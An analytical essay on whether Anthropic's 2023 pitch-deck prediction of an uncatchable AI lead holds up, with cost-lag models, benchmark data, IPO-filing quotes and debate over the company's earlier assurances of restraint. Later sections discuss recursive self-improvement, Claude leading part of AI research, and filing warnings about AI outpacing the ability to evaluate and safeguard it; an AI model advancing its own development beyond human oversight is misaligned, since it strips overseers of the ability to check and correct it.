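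Vipra and Korinek replied that the barriers were still high for the most advanced models. They cited research on "imitation models", which developers train on the outputs of a stronger model. These models look similar to the original on general questions but lack its breadth and depth. Koala's result is consistent with this, because it came from ordinary chatbot questions. Vicuna's $300 cost also didn't include the cost of LLaMA, which Meta had already paid. Sernau had good evidence that adapting a capable model was cheap, but very little about the cost of building a better one.

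They did accept part of his argument. They thought trade secrets might matter less than he suspected his colleagues believed, and that companies might instead dominate by controlling the products and services around a model.

The memo's case also depends on somebody continuing to give good models away, and there are commercial reasons to do so. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta makes its money from advertising, so releasing its models for free did not undercut its main business. Meta had also arrived late, and a model behind the frontier would have been hard to sell. Other well-funded followers may decide the same way, so open-weight releases may be a more dependable source of competition than they first appear.

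DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provided a stronger example in January 2025. According to Grogan, its R1 model matched or exceeded the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. The underlying model had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them at each step, and DeepSeek reduced the cost further by storing numbers less precisely during training. It published these methods, so other developers could copy them.

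Grogan compares the $6 million with Dario Amodei's 2024 projection that training a frontier model would cost $5 to 10 billion by 2025 or 2026, and says the difference refutes the idea that high costs protect the leaders. I don't think it does, because DeepSeek matched an existing capability, while Amodei was talking about models more capable than any at the time. Vipra and Korinek also warn that published training costs often leave out the trial runs before the final one. Still, the example shows that a follower may be able to match an existing model for far less than the next one will cost, and we can estimate how long that takes with a simple mathematical model.

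### How far behind is a follower with a tenth of the budget?

Suppose a leader trains a model for $1 billion, and a follower has $100 million. Better chips and methods reduce the cost of reaching that same capability by a factor *a* each year. After *t* years, it costs $1 billion divided by *a*^t. The follower can afford it once *a*^t reaches 10, so:

catch-up lag = ln(10) / ln(*a*)

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion training a model and a follower has $100 million. If the cost of matching that model falls threefold each year, it drops to $333 million after one year and $111 million after two, and the follower can afford it after 2.1 years. If the cost falls sixfold each year, the follower can afford it after 1.3 years. For other budgets, the delay in years is the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which costs fall each year.

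| Leader's budget compared with follower's | Lag if costs fall threefold a year | Lag if costs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

The follower's lag grows slowly as the budget gap widens. It only doubles when the leader's budget goes from 10 times the follower's to 100 times. OpenAI told its investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, against 1.4 for Anthropic. If training budgets were proportional to capacity, which is only roughly right, that difference would put Anthropic two or three months behind.

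Growing budgets reduce the lag further, even if the follower never spends more than a tenth as much as the leader. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled each year. If both companies triple their spending each year while costs fall threefold, the follower is only about one year behind.

These estimates assume that the follower can buy chips, hire staff and learn new methods as soon as it has the money. Each of these takes time, which makes the lag longer. But a follower already knows that the capability is possible and can skip some of the leader's failed experiments.

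In this model, the follower never catches up while it has a tenth of the leader's budget, but it doesn't fall further behind either. If it matches the leader's budget, the lag disappears. So the model supports the claim that followers stay behind while leaders outspend them, but not the claim that a lead becomes impossible to close. How much a two-year lag matters depends on customers, many of whom may be satisfied with a model as good as the best ones from two years ago.

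### When AI speeds up the leader's research

For the lag to grow, the leader's own research must speed up faster than its methods spread. Let the leader's methods and chips cut its costs by a factor *a*_L each year, and the follower's by a smaller factor *a*_F. For a capability that the leader reaches in year *t*, with the same tenfold budget gap:

catch-up lag = ln(10) / ln(*a*_F) + *t* × (ln(*a*_L) / ln(*a*_F) − 1)

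When the two factors are equal, the second part is zero and the lag stays constant. If the leader's costs fall sixfold each year and the follower's threefold, the lag grows by about 0.63 years every year, from 2.1 years at the start to 4.0 for a capability the leader achieves three years later.

Secrecy alone doesn't make a lead impossible to close. If the follower learns every method six months late, and methods keep improving at a steady rate, secrecy adds six months to the lag but doesn't make it keep growing. The leader needs something that keeps its research moving faster than everyone else's.

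AI systems that do research could make a lead impossible to close. A company's best model would help its staff find better training methods, and the better model they built with those methods would help them more with the next set. This process, called recursive self-improvement, supports the deck's claim better than the other three routes do. A follower with a weaker model would get less help and might improve more slowly each year, even with the same budget.

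But this route may conflict with the first one, in which sales pay for the next model. If the leader sells its best model, competitors can use it for their own research and perhaps train on its outputs. If it keeps the model to itself, it gives up revenue. It could sell a weaker version and use the stronger one internally, but then customers would compare its second-best model with its competitors' best.

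The time experiments take may also limit the acceleration. If a research project spends half its time waiting for training runs, it would go only twice as fast even if AI did everything else instantly. More chips would shorten the wait, so a leader with many more of them would benefit more from AI researchers than a follower would.

Vipra and Korinek briefly considered this possibility in 2023. They wrote that if models could improve themselves even a little at a time, technological change would become rapid and sustained. First movers would then keep their advantage only if they invested even more in research, production, marketing and distribution at the same time.

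Faster research could also widen the gap in capability while shortening the lag in years. Suppose everyone learns the leader's methods after six months. If costs fall threefold each year, six months of private progress makes the leader's money go 1.7 times as far as the follower's. If the leader also has ten times the budget, its effective budget is about 17 times the follower's, and the follower is 2.6 years behind. Now suppose AI speeds up research until costs fall a hundredfold each year. Six months of private progress then makes the leader's money go ten times as far, so its effective budget is 100 times the follower's, but the lag falls to one year. A follower only a year behind could therefore face a much more capable competitor, and if that year were long enough for the leader to take over its markets, catching up later might not help.

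## Whether the leaders of 2025 and 2026 can be caught

Anthropic told investors what would happen after the best models of 2025/26, so its prediction can't fail until companies have had time to train the next ones. In November 2026 the leading companies were still releasing models from that period. The evidence so far can only show whether followers were already falling further behind in 2025 and 2026, which would make the prediction look more likely, or keeping pace, which would make it look less likely.

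The prediction fails only if a company outside the group that trained the best models of 2025/26 catches up. OpenAI overtaking Anthropic in 2027, or the reverse, would not disprove it, because both are in that group. "Catch up" presumably means matching the leaders' current models, since plenty of companies can match a model that is two years old.

We can therefore ask whether one leader can overtake another, whether a new company can join them, and whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can keep up. A new company reaching the frontier would most clearly refute the deck's prediction that no one could catch the leaders.

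### Leaders overtaking each other

If we count the developer of the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's capabilities index as the leader, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay in first place was about seven weeks. The mean was also about seven weeks, so long stays must have been rare.

Most of these changes were probably small. The index rose 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 1.4 points a month. At that rate the top score rises by little more than two points in seven weeks, and a gap that narrow may depend on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Seven weeks is also much less time than a company needs to plan, train and release a new generation, so a company that took the lead had usually started work on its model long before it knew whose score it had to beat. The record is good evidence that several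 companies were close together, but weaker evidence that a company can lose a large lead, because no company had one on this index.

Anthropic's own history is a better test of that. In early 2023, OpenAI had perhaps ten times as much money as Anthropic. Under the simple catch-up model, that gap means a lag of about one year if both budgets triple annually. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on Epoch's index in March 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out. The match is partly luck, since neither company's budget grew that steadily. Anthropic then raised enough money that the gap was no longer tenfold. In May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) described it as a former underdog that had moved ahead in several areas.

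The order changed again within months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, thought Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when users disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. By late October he considered Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model, at least until OpenAI's next release. Google's Argon was still under evaluation, and he doubted that it would match Opus 5.5. This is one experienced user's judgement, but the changes in order he describes fit Epoch's longer record. Anthropic then released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

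Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent to $16.8 billion during its bad quarter. A company in the leading group can apparently fall behind for a few months, keep growing, and return to the front. This supports the deck's prediction because it suggests that the group's membership is much more stable than its ranking.

### New companies at the frontier

Two companies that had not been announced when Anthropic's deck leaked became important competitors in about two years. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek the same year. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. xAI spent heavily on data centres, and its Grok 4, released in July 2025, was close to the best models available.

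xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has since become one of Anthropic's suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic's agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceXAI's computing capacity, over terms that run into 2029. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month. The deal shows that a newcomer can build computing capacity on a scale that a leader wants to rent. It could also mean that SpaceXAI earns more by renting out its chips than by training its own models on them, which would be a poor sign for its chances of staying at the frontier.

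Neither company's success refutes the deck's prediction, because both entered the field before the 2025/26 models were finished. If either trained one of the best of those models, it is one of the companies that nobody is supposed to catch. Their success still removes a reason to believe the prediction. OpenAI's head start of several years did not stop newcomers in 2023, so for the prediction to come true, something would have to make entry much harder after 2026.

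Cost is the most obvious thing that could keep rivals from catching the leaders. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest runs as far as 2045.

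A newcomer with a tenth of Anthropic's budget for that year would need about $7 billion, close to what Anthropic spent in all of 2025. That is far more than the billion dollars that was supposed to pay for a frontier model in the deck. It is probably too much for a typical start-up, but not yet for the largest technology companies or a government. SpaceX, for example, raised $75 billion when it went public in 2026. A newcomer would also start with few customers, so it could use most of its chips for research and training, while Anthropic needs many of its chips to run Claude.

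Grogan doubts that the largest training run is necessary. He points out that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It was the first such decrease between OpenAI's generations. OpenAI got better results by doing more work on a smaller model after pre-training. Models can also improve their answers by working through a problem for longer when someone uses them. Grogan concludes that spending on pre-training no longer protects the leaders. But work after pre-training also takes chips, as does longer reasoning for millions of customers. A company can move money from one stage to another, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and one with more money can still do more at every stage.

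Long contracts could make entry harder by tying up computing capacity. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. It also plans to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. A newcomer that wants the same data centres in 2027 may have to wait or pay more. Anthropic also trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to its co-founder Tom Brown in a video for investors transcribed by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). This gives it more options in a shortage than a newcomer whose software works on only one kind of chip.

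The contracts are a risk for Anthropic too. If a competitor offers an equally good model and prices fall, Anthropic still owes the money. Its suppliers also have good reasons to sell to others. Google and SpaceXAI build competing models, and Microsoft has long backed OpenAI.

### How closely open-weight models follow

Epoch measures how long open-weight models take to match the best score any model has reached on its index. It put the average at about three months up to October 2025 and about four months in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier on cybersecurity tasks.

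For a tenfold budget gap, the simple catch-up model predicts longer lags, from about ten months to two years depending on how fast costs fall and budgets grow. We can also run the calculation backwards and ask how unequal the budgets would have to be to produce the lags that Epoch and the Institute measured:

budget ratio = (*a* × *g*)^*t*

As before, *a* is the factor by which costs fall each year, and *t* is now the lag in years. The new term, *g*, is the factor by which both budgets grow each year.

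| Lag | Budgets steady, costs fall threefold | Budgets triple, costs fall threefold | Budgets triple, costs fall sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 7 months | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 5.4 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 9 times | 18 times |

We would expect a four-month lag if the leader had 1.5 to 2.5 times the follower's budget. Some open-weight developers may have budgets that large, but DeepSeek's reported training costs suggest that it did not. Followers probably get more from each dollar than the model assumes, since they can copy much of what the leaders have worked out.

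The benchmarks could also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can tune their models for well-known tests, and a model that does well on them may do worse on unfamiliar work. The longer lags the Institute found fit this explanation, though two models are a small sample, and the leading companies may instead be unusually strong at cybersecurity.

The increase in the lag Epoch reports, from three months to four, is too small to tell us much. Even if the increase is real and the lag keeps growing by a month each year, open-weight models would be only six months behind at the end of 2028. A lead that was becoming impossible to close would grow much faster than that.

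Open-weight competition also comes from several developers. Grogan lists three Chinese model families from separate organisations: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM. If one organisation stopped releasing its models, the others could continue, although a change in Chinese government policy could affect all three at once.

Anthropic itself has predicted that rivals might soon match one of its strongest models. In June 2026 it extended Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model, to about 150 more, including some in power, water and healthcare. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected many other AI companies might have models of the same class within six to twelve months. Anthropic had a reason to stress the short timeline, because it wanted these organisations to prepare. Even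 so, the forecast differs greatly from the deck's claim to investors that nobody would catch up.

### Models the public rankings miss

Rankings can include only models that outsiders have been able to test. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted, for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Its absence from the rankings may matter little, because Fable 5.2, released the same day, is a variant of the same underlying model. The part of the lead that the rankings don't show is probably mostly in those two fields.

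Models that a company uses internally before release are harder to account for. Suppose a leader finishes a model and keeps it internal for three months before launching it, and an open-weight developer releases an equal model four months after the launch. Epoch's method would give a lag of four months, but the real lag could be seven. It would be shorter if the follower had also held its model back. The measured lag is therefore a better guide to the choices customers have than to what each company can do internally.

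If the leaders accepted losing sales and kept their best models private for longer each year, the lag between public models could stay at four months while the actual lag grew.

### How much of the research AI does

Recursive self-improvement was the strongest argument that the leaders could build a lead that rivals could not close. Anthropic says "We are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable. But its models already do much more than they did at the start of 2026.

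Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. It also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

These two findings are consistent. If the 26 per cent is a share of research time and Claude does its part instantly, the other 74 per cent still takes as long as before, so research runs at most 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work. The real effect could be larger if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, or smaller if it mostly does experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

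Even a 1.35-fold advantage would matter if only the leader had it. If the leader's costs fall 1.35 times as fast as everyone else's (on a logarithmic scale), the lag grows by about four months each year, so a four-month lag in late 2026 would be about a year by the end of 2028. But followers can rent the leaders' public models or run an open-weight model that is a few months behind. If these help them nearly as much as the leader's own models help the leader, the lag will hardly grow. To widen a lead this way, Anthropic would need AI research assistants that its competitors couldn't match or buy, which is another reason to watch the models it withholds.

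Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, objects that better coding tools are far short of human-level AI. He accepts that AI helps people write and optimise code, but argues that machines able to do anything a person can will need new ideas. If he is right, the leaders may stall until those ideas arrive, which would give followers time to catch up. Their lead could still grow before then, since faster coding and better optimisation could make their research cheaper.

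In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of more than 60 per cent that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A company could reach that point without pulling away from its competitors if several of them got there within a few months of each other.

### The 2026 prospectus beside the deck

Three and a half years after the deck leaked, Anthropic made a far more formal pitch in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. American companies file an S-1 to describe their business and its risks before they first sell shares to the public. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements in it, so companies tend to list almost everything that could go wrong. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, whereas the reported parts of the deck contain none.

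The deck and the prospectus share some of the same ambition. The deck says that AI models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. The prospectus puts the opportunity at $40 trillion, according to Mint, based on the value of the work that the world's "knowledge workers" did in 2025.

The difference is in how secure the lead appears. After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is, in his paraphrase, "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The passages that journalists quote from the filing treat self-improvement mainly as a danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites the concern that models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic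 investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". These quotations confirm that the filing discusses self-improvement, but not that Anthropic's survival as a business depends on it.

If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic no longer thinks that being among the best companies of 2025/26 is enough to stay ahead. The deck can still be right, because the rivals Anthropic fears may be others in that group, such as OpenAI and Google. But an investor who took the deck to mean that Anthropic would be safe once it reached the front would find little support for that in the prospectus.

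An amended version followed on 2 November. *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news article relaying TechCrunch's account of the amendment, describes a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for progress that AI has significantly accelerated. Anthropic wrote that none of its current models had crossed the threshold, but that its tests and projections suggested one might do so soon. It admitted that it had failed to foresee important accelerations before and might do so again. It also did not expect to be able to let Claude develop frontier models safely without substantial human oversight or understanding, even if that became technically possible. "Closing the loop" would then still require people to check the work, at least for a while, and the time this takes would limit how quickly Anthropic could pull away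 from a less careful competitor.

### What would settle the question by 2028

On the evidence up to November 2026, the stronger reading of the prediction looks unlikely. Followers remain months behind, and the measured lag has barely grown. The weaker reading, in which the same few companies stay in front because they can spend the most, is much more plausible. Several observations over the next two years would help to decide between them:

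- **A newcomer's model.** If a company that trained none of the best models of 2025/26 takes first place on a broad index in 2027 or 2028, or stays within about three months of it across several releases, the prediction is wrong. If nobody does so by the end of 2028, the weaker reading has held up so far.
- **The open-weight lag.** A lag of more than a year by the end of 2028, still growing, would be strong evidence for the stronger reading. A lag of three to six months would be strong evidence against it. The comparison should include tests that developers haven't seen, and should count from the date a leader finished its model wherever that is known.
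- **Equals for Mythos.** Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months runs out in June 2027. If most other developers still have nothing comparable by then, the leaders were further ahead than Anthropic itself believed.
- **The pace of research.** The deck would gain its best support if one or two leaders sustained a doubling of their pace and followers didn't. If Clark's forecast comes true and the lag still stays at a few months, then even AI that trains its own successors will not have made the lead impossible to close.

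## How observers set the deck against Anthropic's earlier restraint

Many of the deck's critics cared more about why Anthropic was telling investors that nobody could catch the leaders of 2025/26 than about whether this was true. They had understood that Anthropic did not want a commanding lead, and some later accused it of deceiving either its investors or its supporters. Whether that charge is fair depends on what Anthropic had told people before April 2023, and it had promised very little in public. The stronger assurances come from private conversations, known only from what the listeners remembered or passed on.

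### What Anthropic said in public

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023, about a month before the leak. Anthropic wrote there that it generally didn't publish research that makes AI systems more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating what its best models could do. For example, it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic had since begun to deploy Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had shrunk.

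In the same essay, Anthropic warned that rapid progress "may trigger competitive races" in which companies or countries deploy AI systems they can't trust. It wanted to keep its safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it also thought useful safety research needed models near the frontier, so it did not want to fall far behind. It called this "a balancing act" and said it planned to commit soon to not developing models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards.

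Anthropic did not promise in any of this to stay behind, and it put no limit on how capable a model it would train or how soon it would sell one. Its earlier public statements are consistent with this. Matuschak collected some of them in *Anthropic AI*, a page of his published notes. When Anthropic announced its Series A in May 2021, it said it wanted to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them. In a March 2022 interview, Dario Amodei described the bet he and his colleagues had been making at OpenAI as "basically scaling plus safety".

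A critical history from 2025 quotes a more restrictive early statement of Anthropic's view, that the company shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models "way bigger" than other organisations were building, and should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. That is hard to reconcile with a plan for a model ten times more capable than any then in use. But the history gives no speaker or date for the quotation, so it is weak evidence.

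Several of the deck's ideas were already in the March essay. Anthropic wrote that most or all knowledge work might be automatable in the not-too-distant future, which goes further than the deck's "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also pointed out that training a model still cost far less than building the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so spending had plenty of room to grow. A careful reader of the essay would not have been shocked by a billion-dollar training budget.

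However, the essay contains nothing like the deck's prediction about the lead. Anthropic described competition to the public as a danger, but used it to give investors a reason to hurry. The different audiences probably explain this better than a change of mind does, since the essay and the slides may be only weeks apart.

In *Anthropic*, a separate note on the March essay, Matuschak complained that he found no discussion of anyone's incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". If Anthropic meant to resist these, he thought, it needed to explain how. The deck's request for five billion dollars is a good example of this pressure, because investors who put in that much expect the company to grow.

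### Holding Claude back in 2022

The 2022 decision is the best evidence that Anthropic's restraint was real, because it put the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic, which had a comparable system in May according to one of its engineers, was seeking money from investors the following spring in order to compete.

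The reason Anthropic gave for ending the delay is less reassuring. Anthropic said that other companies' public models had come closer to Claude, but not that Claude had become safer. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the essay, one reader noted that Claude still seemed to be ahead of anything the public could use when it came out. The reader suggested that Anthropic might have been comparing it with models that other companies had built but not yet released. This is plausible, since OpenAI released GPT-4 six days after Anthropic published the essay.

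Readers also disagreed about whether the delay had done any good. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* ranked a company's choices from best to worst by how much each speeds up AI development: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, letting competitors learn about the model, creating excitement with demonstrations, and releasing a product with a lot of publicity. The commenter thought that without ChatGPT the excitement would not have come for a while, since Anthropic was keeping Claude to itself. Another participant doubted that holding Claude back had done much to prevent a race.

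Both may be right. A company that holds back only until its rivals catch up leaves the timing to them. Anthropic could delay its own contribution to the excitement but not OpenAI's, so its restraint made a difference for at most about half a year. After that, Anthropic had a model to sell, a much richer competitor and little revenue.

### What people heard in private

The best-known private assurance was reportedly given to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from June 2024, Amodei gave him the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post adds that this was Anthropic's general attitude around 2022, "although not a hard public commitment". As an example, it cites Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, who said the company wanted to avoid "making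 things worse", including by advancing capabilities or encouraging a race.

Moskovitz's own statement is no longer easy to check. One forum member who says they saw it also says someone later took it down. People in the 2024 discussion were already asking when his conversation with Amodei took place, and the date is still unclear.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, said he had spoken with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. He came away thinking that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and train models at or beyond the frontier, but "would only release access to second-best models", catching up only after another company had raised the level of public models. Gwern thought Claude 1 and Claude 2 fit this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

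A later critique of Anthropic attributes this passage to Moskovitz. That must be a mistake, because the passage opens by remarking that "Dustin" apparently doesn't mind discussing the subject. Gwern's version is much more specific than the single phrase that survives from Moskovitz, so readers who merge the two will think Moskovitz reported a detailed policy.

A third account, from March 2023, comes from the reader who had asked about the gap. The reader recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, so that its research would be relevant, but "not at the actual front of the pack". The quoted words are the reader's paraphrase. The table compares the statements, which don't all restrict the same thing.

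| Statement | Wording | Kind of record | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public essay, March 2023 | "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress" | Published by the company | Publication of capabilities research |
| Amodei to Moskovitz, date unclear | "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch" | Listener's impression, repeated by others | Releases |
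| Amodei to Gwern, October 2022 | "would only release access to second-best models" | Listener's recollection, written in 2024 | Releases, but not training |
| An employee to a forum reader, by March 2023 | "not at the actual front of the pack" | Listener's paraphrase | Apparently capability itself |

### The reactions of April 2023

The private assurances weren't yet widely known when the deck leaked, and readers judged it mostly against Anthropic's reputation for safety. In a forum thread about the report, one commenter called it "terrible news" and saw more people rushing towards human extinction. Another thought Anthropic was following OpenAI's path from safety to capabilities, and had come to believe that political limits on AI were more likely to succeed than technical safety research.

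One much calmer reader said Anthropic was "keeping pace in the arms jog", which they thought was not good news but not very surprising either. Someone else asked people to stop calling it an arms race in case the phrase brought one about, perhaps by attracting the military. The calmer reader replied that an accurate label helps a little, but what companies do matters more.

The compute figures partly support the calmer reading. Readers compared the 10^25 FLOPs planned for Claude-Next with Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 had taken about 2.2 × 10^25, with a likely range from 1 to 5 × 10^25. By the central estimate, Claude-Next would have used a little less than half of GPT-4's training compute, so Anthropic was hardly planning to overtake OpenAI through computing power alone. Another reader calculated that a single H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, could perform 10^25 FLOPs in only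 about 300 years. Ten thousand of them at full speed would take about 12 days, though real training runs are slower.

But a company can help cause a race without leading it. Each new well-funded competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, and so does telling investors that whoever is ahead in 2026 will stay ahead. The alarmed readers had reason to worry about Anthropic's argument, even if its planned training run was not so extraordinary.

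VentureBeat treated the deck mainly as a business story. It wrote that the news might shock anyone who remembered Anthropic as a safety lab, and found the company's commercial focus "on full display". It also noted that Dario Amodei had seen many opportunities to make money from Anthropic's work as early as 2021, so the company's commercial interest was not new.

VentureBeat connected the deck with "industrial capture", the idea that a few people and companies control most of the money and knowledge in AI and will shape its effects on everyone else. This worry differs from the worry about a race, because capture would be a problem even if the two or three companies in control were careful and slow. Anthropic's prediction fits the idea of capture quite well, since the company expected a small group to gain a permanent lead. VentureBeat also reported signs of the opposite, including an open-source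 AI meetup in San Francisco that had grown to 5,000 people.

### The argument of March 2024

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised it as ahead of its competitors. The model's lead over GPT-4 was slight, but people who knew of the private assurances thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some cited the deck as further evidence.

*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post, defended the release on commercial grounds. If OpenAI alone has the best model, it can charge high prices and attract most of the investment. If several companies have comparable models, investors split their money and expect lower profits from each. On this view, Anthropic would slow OpenAI down by competing with it. This defence doesn't fit well with the deck, in which Anthropic told investors to expect the kind of lasting lead that makes high profits possible. A commenter replied that the post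 had missed the main complaint, which was about honesty.

A commenter in another thread made the strongest version of that complaint, which remains an allegation. Amodei had reportedly told investors that he hoped for an insurmountable lead, and had reportedly told Moskovitz and others that he was committed to avoiding any meaningful lead. The commenter argued that if both reports were true, one of the claims looked like a lie.

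Gwern, whose own recollection was part of the evidence, saw no direct contradiction, because a company can be too far ahead for competitors to catch without releasing its best model. He imagined a market in which another company sells the best model, Anthropic sells the second best, and both hold improvements in reserve. If a newcomer spent ten billion dollars on its own model, the two leaders would cut their prices or release those improvements, and the newcomer would end up third with nothing to sell. He compared this to Intel and AMD in processors.

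Suppose, using invented numbers, that the newcomer must spend $10 billion to compete and would earn $15 billion if it reached the top two. If it is certain to succeed, it makes a $5 billion profit. If the leaders' hidden improvements cut its chance to one in two, and third place earns nothing, it can expect to earn $7.5 billion and lose $2.5 billion overall, so it would do better to stay out. In this scenario, holding models back helps make the lead impossible to close, so the restraint is consistent with the ambition.

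The commenter who had made the charge was not persuaded, and thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had asked investors for billions while promising never to sell a product substantially better than its main rival's. Someone replied that investors had already accepted stranger terms from a start-up, clearly OpenAI, that told them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

The comparison shows that investors will accept unusual terms, but OpenAI told its investors what the terms were. The published parts of the deck contain no promise to stay second. Anthropic may have explained such a policy in person. Daniela Amodei said she warned investors who cared only about their return that the company might not suit them, but this is much vaguer than telling them that the best model would stay in the laboratory.

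### Who "anyone" was

A commenter suggested that Anthropic might have meant to get far ahead of newcomers such as the French company Mistral while staying level with or behind OpenAI. The critic found this a strange reading of "anyone" in a pitch deck and assumed the word included OpenAI.

The narrower reading fits the grammar better, since "anyone" has to mean anyone outside the group that trains the best 2025/26 models. In early 2023 almost nobody would have expected OpenAI to drop out of that group within three years, so the sentence is compatible with Anthropic and OpenAI staying level.

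The critic has a stronger case about how investors would have read the deck. Anthropic was asking for money to compete with OpenAI, and it promised a model ten times more capable than the best available. An investor could easily have concluded that Anthropic meant to overtake OpenAI. But Anthropic could have kept even this promise without doing so, since OpenAI might have made a similar gain in the same eighteen months.

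Others in the thread thought the question was too literal, since start-ups routinely oversell themselves to investors. On this view, Anthropic had exaggerated to investors and told the safety community its real plan. The critic replied that predicting an uncatchable lead while intending to avoid any meaningful lead would go far beyond ordinary overselling and might be criminal fraud, though the critic was unsure about the fraud.

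Nothing reported from the deck comes close to establishing that. The prediction was a hedged forecast that didn't name Anthropic as one of the companies. The commenters also didn't identify any Series C investor who felt misled. Those investors have little to complain about, since the company's valuation had risen more than two hundredfold by May 2026. If anyone has a grievance, it is more likely to be someone who gave Anthropic money, advice or years of work because they thought it would hold back.

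### Training a model and releasing it

Gwern's defence depends on the difference between training a powerful model and releasing it. The wording of both statements supports him. Anthropic's prediction was about companies that "train" the best models, while Moskovitz's phrase was about advancing the frontier "with a launch". A company could be consistent with both by training the best model in the world and withholding it until a competitor launched one as good.

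Amodei seems to have held a view like this for years. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes him arguing around 2019 that OpenAI should scale its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, partly to increase its lead time. If her account is right, he wanted to be ahead and was cautious about releases long before the deck, and it would not be surprising if he described the ambition to investors and the caution to people worried about safety.

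The same history shows that the plan is fragile. OpenAI offered GPT-3 commercially in June 2020, which was apparently not what Amodei had wanted. According to Hao, the launch prompted researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta to ask for more resources for large models. A researcher who trains a model quickly to leave time for making it safe needs control over what happens next, which Amodei did not have. He had much more control at Anthropic, but the company also had investors and employees who would want the model sold.

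The distinction doesn't help if the employee in March 2023 meant that Anthropic would keep its capabilities behind the actual frontier, because a secret lead would then have broken the promise as surely as a public one. Gwern's reading also fits poorly with the deck's other prediction, about automating large portions of the economy, since a model can't do that without leaving the laboratory. To earn the returns it described, Anthropic would have to release very capable models at some point. It could still have waited for OpenAI to release first each time, but its income would then have depended on its rival's schedule.

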